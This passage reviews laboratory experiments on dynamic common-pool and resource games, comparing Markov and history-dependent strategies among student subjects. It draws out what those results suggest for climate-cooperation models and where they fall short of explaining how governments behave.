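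Battaglini and colleagues then had another 54 students play single periods in which the payoff included the value that the Markov equilibrium assigns to the stock left at the end. Players who care only about the state should behave the same way in this game as in the long one, but players cannot make threats when there is only one period. In groups of five, contributions differed significantly between the two games at only one of the eight starting stocks. In groups of three, they differed significantly at four, and were higher in the long game each time. At a stock of 35, students in groups of three added 4.2 units on average in the long game and withdrew 7.5 in the one-period game, although few groups in the long game ever reached such a stock.

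Other experiments suggest when players use history-dependent strategies. *An Experimental Investigation of Cooperation in the Dynamic Common Pool Game* (Vespa, 2020) found that players sharing a resource had difficulty cooperating even when the reward for it was large. Equilibrium Markov strategies can explain the most common behaviour, but players used them less as the reward for cooperating increased. According to Battaglini and colleagues, an earlier version of Vespa's study suggests that players may cooperate when they have two actions to choose from but not when they have three. History-dependent strategies may be too complicated when there are many possible actions.

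In *Dynamic Incentives and Markov Perfection*, Vespa and Wilson (2015) varied how players in an experiment affected one another. When a player's action changed both the other's current payoff and the future state, most subjects conditioned on past play and reached the efficient outcome. When the experimenters removed either effect, more subjects reacted only to the state, and behaviour was consistent with the Markov perfect equilibrium. A richer set of states that depended on the players' choices also moved behaviour towards this equilibrium, but small random disturbances did not.

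The basic climate model resembles the cases that favour Markov play. A country's emissions today affect other countries' payoffs only through the future stock, which can take many values. But people do take strategic possibilities into account in such games. In *Experimenting with the transition rule in dynamic games* (Vespa and Wilson, 2019), the state depended on the players' choices in some versions and changed independently of them in others. Subjects adjusted their play between versions as theories of history-dependent strategies predict.

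Even where players react to the state, they may not play the linear equilibrium. Tasneem, Engle-Warnick and Benchekroun (2014), in *An Experimental Study of a Common Property Renewable Resource Game in Continuous Time*, had pairs of subjects extract a shared resource in a game with several equilibria. Different pairs reached different steady states, and simple rules of thumb left about as much of the resource as the best equilibrium would. How much aggressive players extracted depended on the initial stock.

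Wrongly assuming Markov strategies may do little harm for some purposes. Salz and Vespa (2020), in *Estimating Dynamic Games of Oligopolistic Competition*, had subjects play firms that enter and leave a market, then estimated the game as if everyone followed a Markov perfect equilibrium. Some subjects colluded, but the resulting prediction errors were mostly modest. The error could be larger in a climate model, which is often meant to find out how much countries could gain by cooperating.

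None of these experiments can establish how governments behave. The students in Battaglini and colleagues' study earned $20 to $50, joined new groups after each game and had equal resources. Governments deal with the same partners for decades, differ greatly in size and can negotiate, all of which may make it easier to reward and punish past conduct. They also change at elections, and a new government may not want to carry out its predecessor's threats.
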